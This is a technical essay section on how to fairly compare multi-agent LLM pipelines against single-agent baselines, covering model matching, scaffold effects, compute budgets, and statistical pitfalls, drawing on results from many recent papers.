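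The examples can also come from a stronger model. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote the stored skills for Qwen3-Coder-Next, which solved 23% of 30 app-based tasks without them, 40% with useful ones and 20% with harmful ones. The experiment shows that the skills' content matters, but much of the 17-point gain may come from GPT-5.5's knowledge of the tasks.

If an agent fails a task during the test, stores a reflection in its memory and tries the same task again, the reflection counts as part of the structure, like a plan written for a single question. The second attempt counts as extra compute, and the feedback that the first one failed counts as extra information. A control would need the same feedback and another attempt, but no reflection.

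These controls should use the agent's real stored cases, because hand-written ones can produce different results. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents whose experience was out of date. After their own earlier task, the agents succeeded 46% of the time, and 30% of them checked the stored result after their first change. After a hand-written history that included such a check, they succeeded 88% of the time, and 84% checked. The agents were copying the procedure in the example, and the hand-written procedure was better than the one they usually followed.

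## Comparing with the same model, and with several models

Changing a pipeline's examples or structure isolates the effect of that change only if the model stays the same. The pipeline and its control need the same version of the same model, with the same settings, tools and information. Repeating the comparison on weaker and stronger models shows how widely the result holds, since a structure that helps a weak model succeed may do nothing for a strong one.

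Two systems listed under the same scaffold and model names canNOT be assumed to be the same system. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses the public leaderboard of SWE-bench, a set of 500 tasks that each require a fix to a real software project. Three submissions listed the same scaffold and the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. The scaffold had evidently changed between submissions. A report should therefore give the exact model version, the date, the sampling settings and the version of the scaffold's code.

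### A new pipeline against an old baseline

Developers often test a new pipeline on the latest model but take the baseline from an older publication. Results in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) show how misleading this can be. The paper collects published results for three multi-agent pipelines on OpenAI's ChatGPT, then reports new runs of the same pipelines and their single-agent baselines on Gemini-2.0-Flash. The last column of the table shows the mismatched comparison.

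| Pipeline and task | ChatGPT: single agent, pipeline | Gemini: single agent, pipeline | Gain on each model | Gemini pipeline minus ChatGPT single agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetaGPT, HumanEval | 67.0, 87.7 | 90.2, 93.2 | +20.7, +3.0 | +26.2 |
| Self-collaboration, MBPP | 52.2, 68.2 | 79.6, 80.8 | +16.0, +1.2 | +28.6 |
| Debate, GSM8K | 77, 85 | 93.8, 94.6 | +8, +0.8 | +17.6 |

(The published table gives MetaGPT's gain on ChatGPT as 10.7%, which does not match its own scores.)

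MetaGPT, whose agents play the roles of a software team, scores 26 points higher on HumanEval with Gemini than a single agent does with ChatGPT. The change of model accounts for 23.2 of those points, and the pipeline accounts for only 3.0, or about five of the test's 164 problems.

Gains shrink as scores approach 100%, but the pipelines' gains also shrank relative to the room left for improvement. The share of the single agent's errors that they removed fell from 63% to 31% on HumanEval, from 33% to 6% on MBPP, and from 35% to 13% on GSM8K. On the harder AIME competition problems, however, Gao and colleagues still found that the multi-agent system consistently led, although it wrote 11 times as many tokens.

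The baseline can also be the larger model. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* reports that teams of small models outperformed much larger single models on tasks like those in GAIA. This helps someone choose between the two systems, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the team. Isolating it would require testing a small model alone with the same tools, and ideally a team of large models as well.

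### One agent in every role

If all the agents in a pipeline run on the same model, a single agent can play every role in turn. Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, tested this control. It works as follows:

1. The conversation starts with the task and some general instructions.
2. The pipeline's own code decides which role comes next and adds that role's instructions to the end of the conversation.
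3. The model replies with everything so far still in view. If the role uses a tool, the result also joins the conversation.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the pipeline's stopping rule applies.

In the original pipelines, each role was a separate call that received only what the code passed to it. Xu and colleagues ran the pipelines both ways on GPT-4o mini. A search program had designed each pipeline for its benchmark, using either an existing method, AFlow, or the researchers' own, OneFlow.

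| Benchmark | Chain-of-thought prompt | AFlow: separate agents, one agent | OneFlow: separate agents, one agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 90.3 | 90.1, 91.1 | 91.6, 92.1 |
| MBPP | 73.3 | 78.8, 78.8 | 81.1, 81.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 93.6, 92.9 | 93.0, 93.3 |
| MATH | 50.9 | 55.6, 53.8 | 53.4, 54.1 |
| HotpotQA | 71.2 | 72.1, 68.4 | 73.5, 73.5 |
| DROP | 78.9 | 83.1, 81.1 | 81.1, 81.7 |

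The single agent stayed within two points of the separate agents in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was AFlow on HotpotQA, where the single agent scored 3.7 points lower and fell below even a chain-of-thought prompt. Scores there varied by only 0.1 or 0.2 points between runs, so noise is unlikely to explain the drop. On the open model Qwen-3 8B, playing all the roles in one context raised AFlow's HumanEval score from 86.8% to 90.5%. On TravelPlanner, a planning benchmark with tools, the two versions succeeded about equally often.

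Xu and colleagues also prove that the two versions produce the same distribution of transcripts if the tools are deterministic, the choice of the next role depends only on the visible history, and the random choices in sampling are shared. The proof is short because it assumes that each role sees the same history in both versions, so every call has identical inputs. In practice, the single agent also sees earlier messages that the original code would have withheld, and this extra context may help or distract it. The experiment mostly measures the effect of this extra context.

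The control therefore tests whether a pipeline needs separate agents, not whether it needs separate steps. On average, the pipelines scored about 3.6 points above the chain-of-thought prompt, and the single agent kept most or all of that lead. The lead could come from the steps, the roles' instructions, or both, since the instructions, unlike the chain-of-thought prompt, had gone through 20 rounds of automatic design. Putting those instructions into a single prompt would help separate the two effects.

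A single agent may also be cheaper, because a server can reuse its processed history instead of processing it again for each role. Assuming ideal reuse, Xu and colleagues estimate a theoretical saving for GPT-4o mini of about 35% for AFlow and 20% for OneFlow over the six benchmarks.

A single agent can't reproduce a pipeline that mixes models, so the fair baseline is the same pipeline run entirely on each of its models in turn. Xu and colleagues tested AFlow pipelines that combined GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The mixed pipelines never beat the better single-model version by more than half a point, and they trailed it by more than three points on HumanEval and MBPP.

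### Kim and colleagues' 45% rule

The largest matched comparison of agent designs comes from Kim and colleagues, whose preprint appeared in December 2025. The journal version is Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. They tested five designs with the same task prompts and tools:

- **Single agent:** one model acts, observes the result and continues.
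- **Independent:** three agents work alone, and a further step joins their outputs without checking them.
- **Centralized:** an orchestrator assigns work to three agents and combines what they return.
- **Decentralized:** three agents debate over three rounds.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also exchange messages with each other.

Nine models ran each design on four benchmarks, and eight of them ran it on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. The table gives average success rates in percent.

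| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 35 | 63, centralized | 55 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32 | 35, decentralized | 21 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63 | 66, decentralized | 56 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 52 | 51, hybrid | 44 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34 | 35, independent | 28 |
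| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 57 | 35, hybrid | 17 |

The relative changes ranged from +80.8% for centralized teams on Finance Agent to −70.0% for independent teams on PlanCraft, with a mean of −0.3%. In percentage points, the largest gain was 28 and the largest loss was 40.

Kim and colleagues' transcripts suggest why the two tasks differ so much. In financial research, one agent can read regulatory news while others examine company filings and operations. In Minecraft, a single agent looks up an item's recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item. A centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting needed doing.

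They then fitted a regression to predict the score of each configuration. Let P be the single agent's score and A the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, both standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The terms that matter here are

score = … + 0.250 P + 0.040 A − 0.236 P × A + …

Raising A by one unit therefore changes the predicted score by 0.040 − 0.236 P, which is zero at P = 0.17. Kim and colleagues convert this to a single-agent accuracy of about 45%. The rule predicts that more agents help below that level and hurt above it.

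The threshold is very uncertain. The coefficient of 0.040 is not significant (p = 0.487), and its 95% interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the 0.236 were exactly right, that interval would put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

The interaction of −0.236 is also fragile. It is significant (p = 0.004) if the 260 configurations are treated as independent, but they come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to be similar. Cluster-robust standard errors, which allow for this, raise p to 0.105. Kim and colleagues stress that the coefficient of P remains significant after this correction (p = 0.004), but that coefficient is positive and means only that all designs tend to do better where a single agent does well. A related term, under which designs that multiply errors lose more at high baselines, remains significant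 after the cluster correction but not after the correction for testing many hypotheses.

The main evidence that the rule works in practice is a check on 16 combinations of model and benchmark, in which it predicted 15 correctly. Each combination had only 20 tasks, so the typical interval for a score is about ±20 points. Kim and colleagues also compared the single agent with the best of the four teams. If every system had a true accuracy of 25% and independent errors, the best of four teams would still lead a single agent by about 10 points on average. Because this comparison favors the teams, the gains below 45% are less convincing and the losses above it are more convincing. Replacing the best team's score with the average of all four, using their published scores, reduces the correct predictions to 13 of 16. All seven cases at or above 45% still fit the rule, but only six of the nine below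 it do.

The regression was less accurate for newer models. On BrowseComp-Plus, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would be best for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. The three models have the same score on the general capability index that Kim and colleagues used, but their best teams gained 3, 14 and 14 points. General capability alone therefore doesn't predict how much a team will add. In the journal version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

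### Testing the rule on customer service

All six benchmarks have an agent work on a task alone. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested whether the rule also applies when an agent talks to a customer. They used τ²-bench, in which an agent handles airline, retail or telecom requests under a written policy, and another language model plays the customer. They preregistered their plan, logged every change to it, and ran about 7,950 conversations.

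Yang and Shi's multi-agent system had an orchestrator that planned and spoke to the customer, a database agent that used the tools, and a policy advisor. The same model filled all three roles and also ran as a single agent. They compared the two systems on each combination of model and domain, which they call a cell, with 50 tasks per cell and three attempts at each task.

To limit the multi-agent system's spending, they gave all its agents one shared budget, or ledger, for each conversation. It counts only completion tokens, the ones a model writes, including hidden reasoning and messages between agents. In a pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so a budget for all tokens would mostly have charged the team for rereading its prompts. The ledger works in four steps:

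1. The single agent runs without a limit. The budget unit U is the number of tokens that 75% of its conversations stay within.
2. The team gets B = 4U tokens per conversation. Four is the smallest whole multiple that would have covered every single-agent conversation in the calibration runs.
3. Before each call, the ledger sets the most it may write, m = min(B − C, U), where C is what all the agents have written so far. It then records the actual use.
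4. When little is left, a notice tells the system to finish with the customer. When less than a typical call's worth remains, the conversation ends and the benchmark scores it as it stands.

The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 cells that passed the automatic checks for malfunctions, and tied in the other. Across the 12 cells in the main analysis, the weighted mean gain was −28 points (95% interval −44 to −12). Only two cells had a single-agent score clearly below 45%, the threshold below which the rule predicts a gain, and the team lost by 13 and 22 points in those cells. The rule predicted the direction correctly in ten of the 12 cells that were clearly on one side of the threshold, but always predicting a win for the single agent would have been correct in all 12.

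The budget explains much of the team's loss. Conversations that used up the budget account for 74% of the loss, and the single agent had no limit. However, a limit of U lowered the single agent's score by only 4.0 and 6.7 points in the two cells where Yang and Shi tried one. Without a limit, the team matched the single agent in one of the two low cells, while writing 5.5 times as many tokens, and still lost by 10 points in the other. Yang and Shi did not run the team without a limit in any cell above 45%, where it lost most, so the mean of −28 applies to a team on a limited budget.

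The comparison also breaks the rule about equal information, because the single agent saw the tool definitions but the orchestrator planned without them. As a result, the database agent carried out only 25% of the orchestrator's write orders exactly as issued, while the registered plan required 90%. Yang and Shi report this failure as a deviation from their plan. A repair raised the figure to 72% in a small trial (13 of 18 orders), but they did not repeat the main experiment with it. Part of the measured loss may therefore come from the orchestrator's lack of tool definitions.

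In three cells, they also ran a control much like Xu and colleagues'. One agent planned and reviewed in a single context, with the same ledger as the team.

| Model and domain | Single agent | Single agent with planning and review | Team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecom | 34.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5-nano, telecom | 32.7 | 27.3 | 19.3 |
| GPT-5-nano, airline | 42.7 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

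In both telecom cells, the agent that planned and reviewed in one context did not perform significantly differently from the ordinary single agent, and the team did significantly worse than either. This suggests that dividing the work caused the loss, rather than the extra planning. But the agent with planning and review could see the tool definitions, so the control doesn't separate the effect of dividing the work from that of the missing information.

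The simulated customer is also part of the test conditions. Yang and Shi used GPT-5.2 as the customer throughout, then repeated three airline cells with GPT-4.1, the benchmark's default. For GPT-5-nano, the team's gain rose from 2.7 points to 10.0 (interval 1.3 to 19.3), the only significant gain in the study. The 7.3-point rise is not significant (interval −3.3 to 18.0), and the gains in the other two cells fell slightly. GPT-5-nano's single-agent score also fell with GPT-4.1 as the customer, from 42.7% to 37.3%. If the choice of customer could move a baseline across 45%, a rule with its threshold there would be hard to apply.

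### Why weak baselines seem to gain most

The claim that pipelines help weak models more than strong ones is usually based on a plot of the gain against the single agent's score. Such a plot slopes downward even if the pipeline has no effect, because the single agent's score appears on both axes. If that score is low by chance, the model looks weak and the gain looks large.

Suppose a single agent and a team both have a true accuracy of 50% on every model. In a small test, each happens to score either 45 or 55, with equal chances. There are four equally likely outcomes:

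| Single agent | Team | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 45 | 55 | +10 |
| 55 | 45 | −10 |
| 55 | 55 | 0 |

The average gain is +5 points when the single agent scores 45% and −5 points when it scores 55%. A line through these averages has a slope of −1 and crosses zero at 50%. Teams make no difference to any model here, but a researcher might conclude from the line that they help below 50% accuracy and hurt above it.

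Real differences between models weaken the effect but do not remove it. Yang and Shi prove that, in a large sample with independent errors, the fitted slope approaches

λβ − (1 − λ),

where β is the true slope and λ is the share of the variance in baseline scores that reflects real differences. If β is zero and real differences make up 80% of the variance, the fitted slope is still −0.2. If the two systems' errors are positively correlated, as is likely when they attempt the same tasks, the bias is smaller.

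A line fitted to the published scores from Kim and colleagues' 16 validation cases shows the average team's gain falling by about 0.48 points for each additional point of baseline accuracy. With 20 tasks per case, chance should account for about a fifth of the variance in the baselines, so this bias alone could produce a slope of about −0.2. Solving the formula for β gives roughly −0.35. Some of this decline is therefore probably real, but 16 noisy cases cannot show how much.

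Yang and Shi fix this by measuring a model's strength for each cell as its average single-agent score in the other two domains. A lucky run in telecom then cannot affect both the gain in telecom and the measure of strength. They prove that it can make a real slope look flatter but cannot create one. With this method, the slope was −0.41, and the interval from −1.51 to 0.68 is too wide to show whether the gain declines with strength. The gains varied far more between cells than chance would explain, and 12 cells were too few to average out this variation.

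The new measure also changes which models count as weak. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 34% in telecom but averaged 78% in the other two domains, so its low telecom score reflects the domain more than the model. Scores from other domains are useful for measuring a model's general capability, but not how hard a particular task is for it. A simpler alternative is to split the repeated runs, using some to measure the baseline and the rest to compute the gain. Yang and Shi found a slope of −0.44 this way, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.07.

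### Tasks too long for a single call

A model cannot repair a large software project in a single call, because it has to read files, make changes and run tests. The control for a long task is therefore a minimal scaffold that runs one agent in a plain loop, with the same tools and task description as the pipeline and a simple stopping rule. It has no separate planner, reviewer or other roles. Comparing the pipeline with this loop measures the effect of the additional structure, but not the effect of the loop itself.

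A simple scaffold can score about as well as scaffolds with more tools. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Mini-swe-agent has a single tool, which runs commands and stops any that run longer than 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no such time limit. For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six pairwise differences between scaffolds was significant, a gap of 1.7 points between Pi and OpenCode. Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two scaffolds.

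METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached a similar result with commercial products. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with METR's two default scaffolds, a ReAct loop and Triframe, which consults an advisor before each action. It compared them on time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. Claude Code did not outperform the defaults with Claude Opus 4.5, nor did Codex with GPT-5.

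Other comparisons find much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. *Coding Agents Have Converged* finds that models with at least two scaffolds on the SWE-bench leaderboard had a median spread of 15.6 points between their best and worst scaffolds. Repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold had a median spread of 5.4 points, so variation between submissions probably doesn't explain the whole 15.6-point spread. But that spread also reflects each team's prompts, tools and budget.

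Small tests can exaggerate such differences. Zhang and colleagues changed only the scaffold setting in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and GPT-4o's score on 15 retail tasks ranged from 0.400 to 0.667, a difference of four tasks. When they repeated an identical run with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks. The ReAct scaffold was the worst of the four for all three models they tested, which is somewhat better evidence that the scaffold matters. Another of the four is a few-shot agent, and Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that its examples for the airline domain overlap with the test set, so the choice of scaffold can also introduce leaked answers.

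### Scaffolds made for one model

A minimal scaffold may put some models at a disadvantage. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) points out that developers optimize some scaffolds together with a family of models, through the system prompt, the format of the tools or the model's later training. A model trained in its developer's scaffold may do badly in an unfamiliar loop because the commands look different. The gain measured for a pipeline built on the familiar scaffold would then include the effect of this match. This may have contributed to the result in Nadgir and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-5.4 scored 44 points higher in OpenAI's Codex CLI than in CORE-Agent. METR's result shows that a model does not always do better in its developer's scaffold.

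To measure how far a scaffold suits one model, a researcher can run two models, A and B, in the pipeline and in the minimal scaffold:

[S(A, pipeline) − S(A, minimal)] − [S(B, pipeline) − S(B, minimal)].

This is an interaction like the one between examples and structure, and it needs as many cases. A large positive value means the pipeline's gain depends on model A. If A has its own scaffold, that scaffold should be a third condition, because a builder would use it if they didn't use the pipeline.

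Models can respond differently to a scaffold even before they are trained as assistants. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) adapted two scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands, for base models, which have learned only to continue text. They gave each model the opening steps of another model's attempt as a guide. On SWE-bench Verified, switching from SWE-agent to OpenHands raised the share of tasks Qwen3.5-9B solved from 21.85% to 32.95% but lowered Qwen3-30B's from 7.38% to 4.00%, an interaction of 14.5 points. Assistant training cannot have caused this interaction, although the models' pretraining text may have included records of agents at work.

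Rankings of models tend to be more stable than their scores. Qin and colleagues' six base models ranked similarly in both scaffolds, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. However, Hardy and colleagues found that this stability depends on the benchmark. On a scale where 1 means that scaffolds rank the models consistently, their estimate was 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.151 for OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing. The OnlineMind2Web estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.004 to 0.577. They recommend testing the same models in several scaffolds whenever the conclusion is about the models.

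Official evaluators have a different reason to try several scaffolds. The British government's AI Security Institute wants to test models at the upper limit of their abilities so that it does not underestimate dangerous ones. The institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* concerns elicitation, the use of prompts, tools and other methods to bring out what a trained model can do. Starace cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with little elicitation and 62.2% with a great deal.

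The best score from such a search estimates what a model can do with help, not the effect of structure. It is still a useful standard for the minimal scaffold, which should get as much elicitation as the pipeline.

Comparisons also need current models. Starace cites an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor of 4,766 papers, in which the median paper's models were 10.85 points behind the best available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Pipelines have often helped older models more than newer ones, so a gain measured on an older model may be out of date by the time the paper appears. Including at least one current model would show whether the gain still holds.

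## Giving both sides the same compute

A pipeline and a few-shot prompt with the same model and examples can still use different amounts of computation. If the prompt makes one call and the pipeline makes thirty, the pipeline may score higher simply because it had more attempts. Adding examples to the prompt doesn't correct for this, since the model still gets only one attempt. Ruling out extra computation as the explanation requires another control that uses as much computation as the pipeline but lacks its structure.

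*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) shows how misleading a one-call baseline can be. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B debated each of 1,017 problems from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and less typical numbers. Each copy answered, then twice read the other nine answers and revised its own, and a vote decided the final answer. Debate scored 58.8%, against 25.6% for one copy with one attempt. But ten copies that revised their answers twice without seeing the others scored 61.0%. Reading the other answers therefore added nothing, since the repeated attempts and the vote were enough to produce the entire 33-point lead.

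### What to make equal

Compute can be measured in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which system appears to use less. In the last round of that experiment, each team made ten calls and wrote about the same amount, but each debater also read nine other answers. The table gives the debaters' compute use as a multiple of the isolated copies' use.

| Quantity made equal | Debate's use, as a multiple | What the choice favours |
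| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls or responses | 1.0 | Systems with long prompts and replies, since every call counts as one |
| Thinking tokens | – | Pipelines whose agents exchange long messages, which don't count |
| All tokens written | 1.04 | Pipelines whose agents read a lot and write little |
| Processor time | 1.4 | The same pipelines, but less strongly |
| Money | 1.9 | Whichever side gains from current prices and discounts |
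| All tokens, read or written | 3.4 | Systems that don't reread earlier text |

Thinking tokens are those a reasoning model writes before its answer, and this Qwen model has no separate thinking phase. The row for money assumes that writing a token costs five times as much as reading one. The row for processor time uses the formulas from Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026). On their hardware, writing a token takes about 12.5 times as long as reading one, because the processor must fetch the model's weights from memory for every new token but can read a prompt's tokens together.

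Matching elapsed time favours systems that work in parallel, provided the experimenter lets them do so. Ten independent samples can run side by side and take little longer than one, while a planner has to finish before the next step starts.

Builders will usually care most about money or elapsed time. For a claim about causes, the most convincing measure is the one that favours the competing system, such as total tokens when the pipeline wins or responses alone when the single agent wins. Publishing the number of calls, tokens read and tokens written for each system lets readers convert between measures, even if the study limited only written tokens, as Yang and Shi's ledger did.

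### Longer reasoning or more samples

A single agent can use a larger budget to reason for longer or to answer several times. Longer reasoning is the simpler option, but raising the token limit doesn't guarantee that a model will reason for longer. In one experiment below, Qwen3 had a limit of 10,000 thinking tokens but used about 1,300 on average.

Asking the model to review its own answer uses up the compute budget but can lower accuracy. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 review its answers to 200 GSM8K questions twice, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. Wunderlich and colleagues also found that repeated self-review scored below a single chain-of-thought answer.

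Self-consistency can absorb a budget of almost any size. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one with probability p on each independent attempt. The majority of n attempts, with n odd, is right with probability

Σₖ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summing over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

With p = 0.6, this rises from 0.60 for one attempt to 0.65 for three and 0.73 for nine. With p = 0.4, it falls from 0.40 to 0.35 and 0.27. Voting therefore helps on questions that the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong, so the gain levels off as samples accumulate. (With more than two possible answers, the wrong ones may scatter, and the right one can win with less than half the votes.)

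The method also requires answers that a program can compare. Numbers and multiple-choice letters are easy to count, but two essays or treatment plans will rarely match exactly. For a pipeline with several stages, voting after each stage makes a stronger control because one early mistake doesn't ruin the whole run. The samples should come from the tuned few-shot prompt. Otherwise, the control matches the pipeline's compute budget but not its examples.

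### Debate with nine responses

Huang and colleagues ran the simplest matched comparison. They tested a published debate method on GPT-3.5 Turbo, keeping its prompts, three agents and two rounds of revision. The original test used 100 GSM8K questions and compared debate with self-consistency over three samples, one per agent. Huang and colleagues used all 1,319 test questions and gave self-consistency as many responses as debate.

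| Responses per question | Self-consistency | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 82.5 | – |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

A single response scored 76.7%. Debate with nine responses appears to add 6.3 points, but voting over nine independent responses adds 11.5. The 5.2-point gap has an interval of about ±2.7 if we treat the runs as independent samples, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The second round of debate added nothing, while three more independent responses raised the vote's score by 2.9 points.

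Matching compute by number of responses favoured debate, because its later responses came from longer prompts. If total tokens had been matched instead, self-consistency would have had more than nine samples. Still, the result covers only one old model, one arrangement of agents and one set of school maths problems.

### Five multi-agent designs with equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested more designs and newer models. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro, without tools. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets that require combining several facts, and from MuSiQue they kept only questions with four linked steps. The single agent had the whole thinking budget for one call. The multi-agent designs divided the same budget among their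 workers:

- **Sequential:** a planner lists steps, a worker carries out each step in turn, and an aggregator gives the answer.
- **Subtask-parallel:** workers solve separate parts of the question at the same time, and an aggregator combines the results.
- **Parallel-roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic each receive the full question, and an aggregator combines their replies.
- **Debate:** two agents answer and criticize each other, and a judge picks the better answer.
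- **Ensemble:** several workers answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

The ensemble resembles self-consistency but uses a judge instead of a vote, so the study has no majority-vote baseline. It includes a second single-agent version that prompts the model to find ambiguities and weigh at least two interpretations before answering. The table gives average accuracy in percent over the four models and two question sets.

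| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Single agent, longer analysis | Sequential | Subtask-parallel | Parallel-roles | Debate | Ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0 | 33.7 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 36.6 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
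| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.4 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent has the highest average at every limit except 100 tokens, which Tran and Kiela consider too few for useful reasoning. Its lead over the best multi-agent design is 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens and 0.3 at 10,000.

The designs nearly tied at the 10,000-token limit, but they used different amounts of compute, because the limit was only a ceiling and the single agent stayed far below it. On FRAMES with Qwen3, the single agent used 1,307 thinking tokens and scored 26.3%, parallel-roles used 4,850 and scored 27.1%, and the ensemble used 5,571 and scored 26.3%. Compute was more closely matched at the 1,000-token limit, where the single agent used 800 tokens and the multi-agent designs used 889 to 1,000.

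Tran and Kiela's published intervals are often only about a point wide, which is too narrow for the number of questions. But they report how often each system was right when the other was wrong on MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens, which allows a paired test. With Qwen3, only the single agent was right on 96 of 1,175 questions, and only the sequential pipeline was right on 60, a difference of 3.1 ± 2.1 points (p = 0.004). With Gemini-2.5-Flash, the counts were 124 and 72, a difference of 4.4 ± 2.3 points (p = 0.0002). The single agent's advantage over the sequential pipeline on MuSiQue is therefore well supported for these two models.

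Debate did better with Gemini-2.5-Pro. On MuSiQue, it beat the ordinary single agent at every token limit, for example by 44.4% to 41.3% at 1,000 tokens. The single agent with longer analysis narrowed the gap and matched debate at 2,000 tokens. Longer analysis also raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's MuSiQue score at 2,000 tokens from 33.4% to 36.9%, but it lowered Qwen3's from 27.1% to 23.9%. The best way to use a single agent's token budget evidently depends on the model.

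### When the budget setting doesn't control the budget

The Gemini results are harder to interpret because Google's API treats the thinking budget as a guide. Tran and Kiela compared the API's count of thinking tokens with an estimate based on the visible thoughts. With Gemini-2.5-Flash as the single agent and a budget of 10,000 tokens, the API reported 1,687 thinking tokens on MuSiQue, but the visible thoughts came to about 359, hardly more than with a budget of 1,000. Some of the reasoning may be hidden. If so, the visible thoughts are a poor measure of compute too.

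Switching between the two counts can even change which system appears to have used more tokens. In the 1,000-token comparison that debate won on Gemini-2.5-Pro, the API reported 661 tokens for debate and 816 for the single agent, but the visible thoughts suggest 760 and 390. People outside Google can't tell from these figures whether debate used more or less computation than the single agent.

Small budgets caused another problem. When Tran and Kiela set Gemini-2.5-Pro's thinking budget to 100 tokens, the single agent used 84 on FRAMES and the sequential pipeline used 281. A minimum budget for each call would explain this, since the pipeline splits its budget over several calls. The pipeline scored 65.4% and the single agent 36.8%, and this gap contributes heavily to the multi-agent lead in the table's first row. For the two open models, where the researchers could enforce the limit, debate's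 average lead at 100 tokens is 2.2 points, compared with 8.0 across all four models.

Tran and Kiela matched the budget they requested, the only quantity they could set directly. For a closed model, it would be safer to repeat the comparison matching money or total tokens instead and see whether the conclusion holds. Their results for the open models are better evidence about equal compute.

### The argument from information theory

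Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win, based on the data processing inequality. This theorem says that processing a piece of data cannot add information about something outside it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that agents pass on in a multi-agent system. The system computes M from C, possibly with some randomness.
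2. Anyone who already knows C therefore learns nothing more about Y from M. In symbols, Y ↔ C ↔ M is a Markov chain.
3. The data processing inequality then gives I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another.
4. To turn this into a statement about accuracy, let Pₑ(X) be the lowest error rate that any method can achieve when it sees only X.
5. Take any method of answering from M. Someone with C can generate M exactly as the multi-agent system would, then apply the same method. The error rate is the same.
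6. Every method that works from M thus has an equally good counterpart that works from C, so Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M).

For example, suppose a question has four equally likely answers. The context determines which one is right, so it carries two bits of information about the answer. A worker's message only narrows the choice to two, so it carries one bit. The best possible reader always answers correctly from the context but is wrong half the time when given only the message.

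The proof is correct, but it assumes perfect use of the context. Pₑ(C) is the error rate of the best possible method, and a real model may do far worse. For example, a hard maths problem contains everything needed to determine its answer, so Pₑ(C) is zero, yet a model can still fail to solve it. The proof also leaves out the thinking budget. We therefore cannot predict from the theorem alone which system will win with 1,000 tokens.

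It also assumes that the messages come only from C. If an agent searches the web and finds a document R, its message depends on both C and R and may contain more about the answer than C does, so the inequality no longer applies to C and M. It applies again if the single agent has the same tool and retrieves the same document, because its context then includes R.

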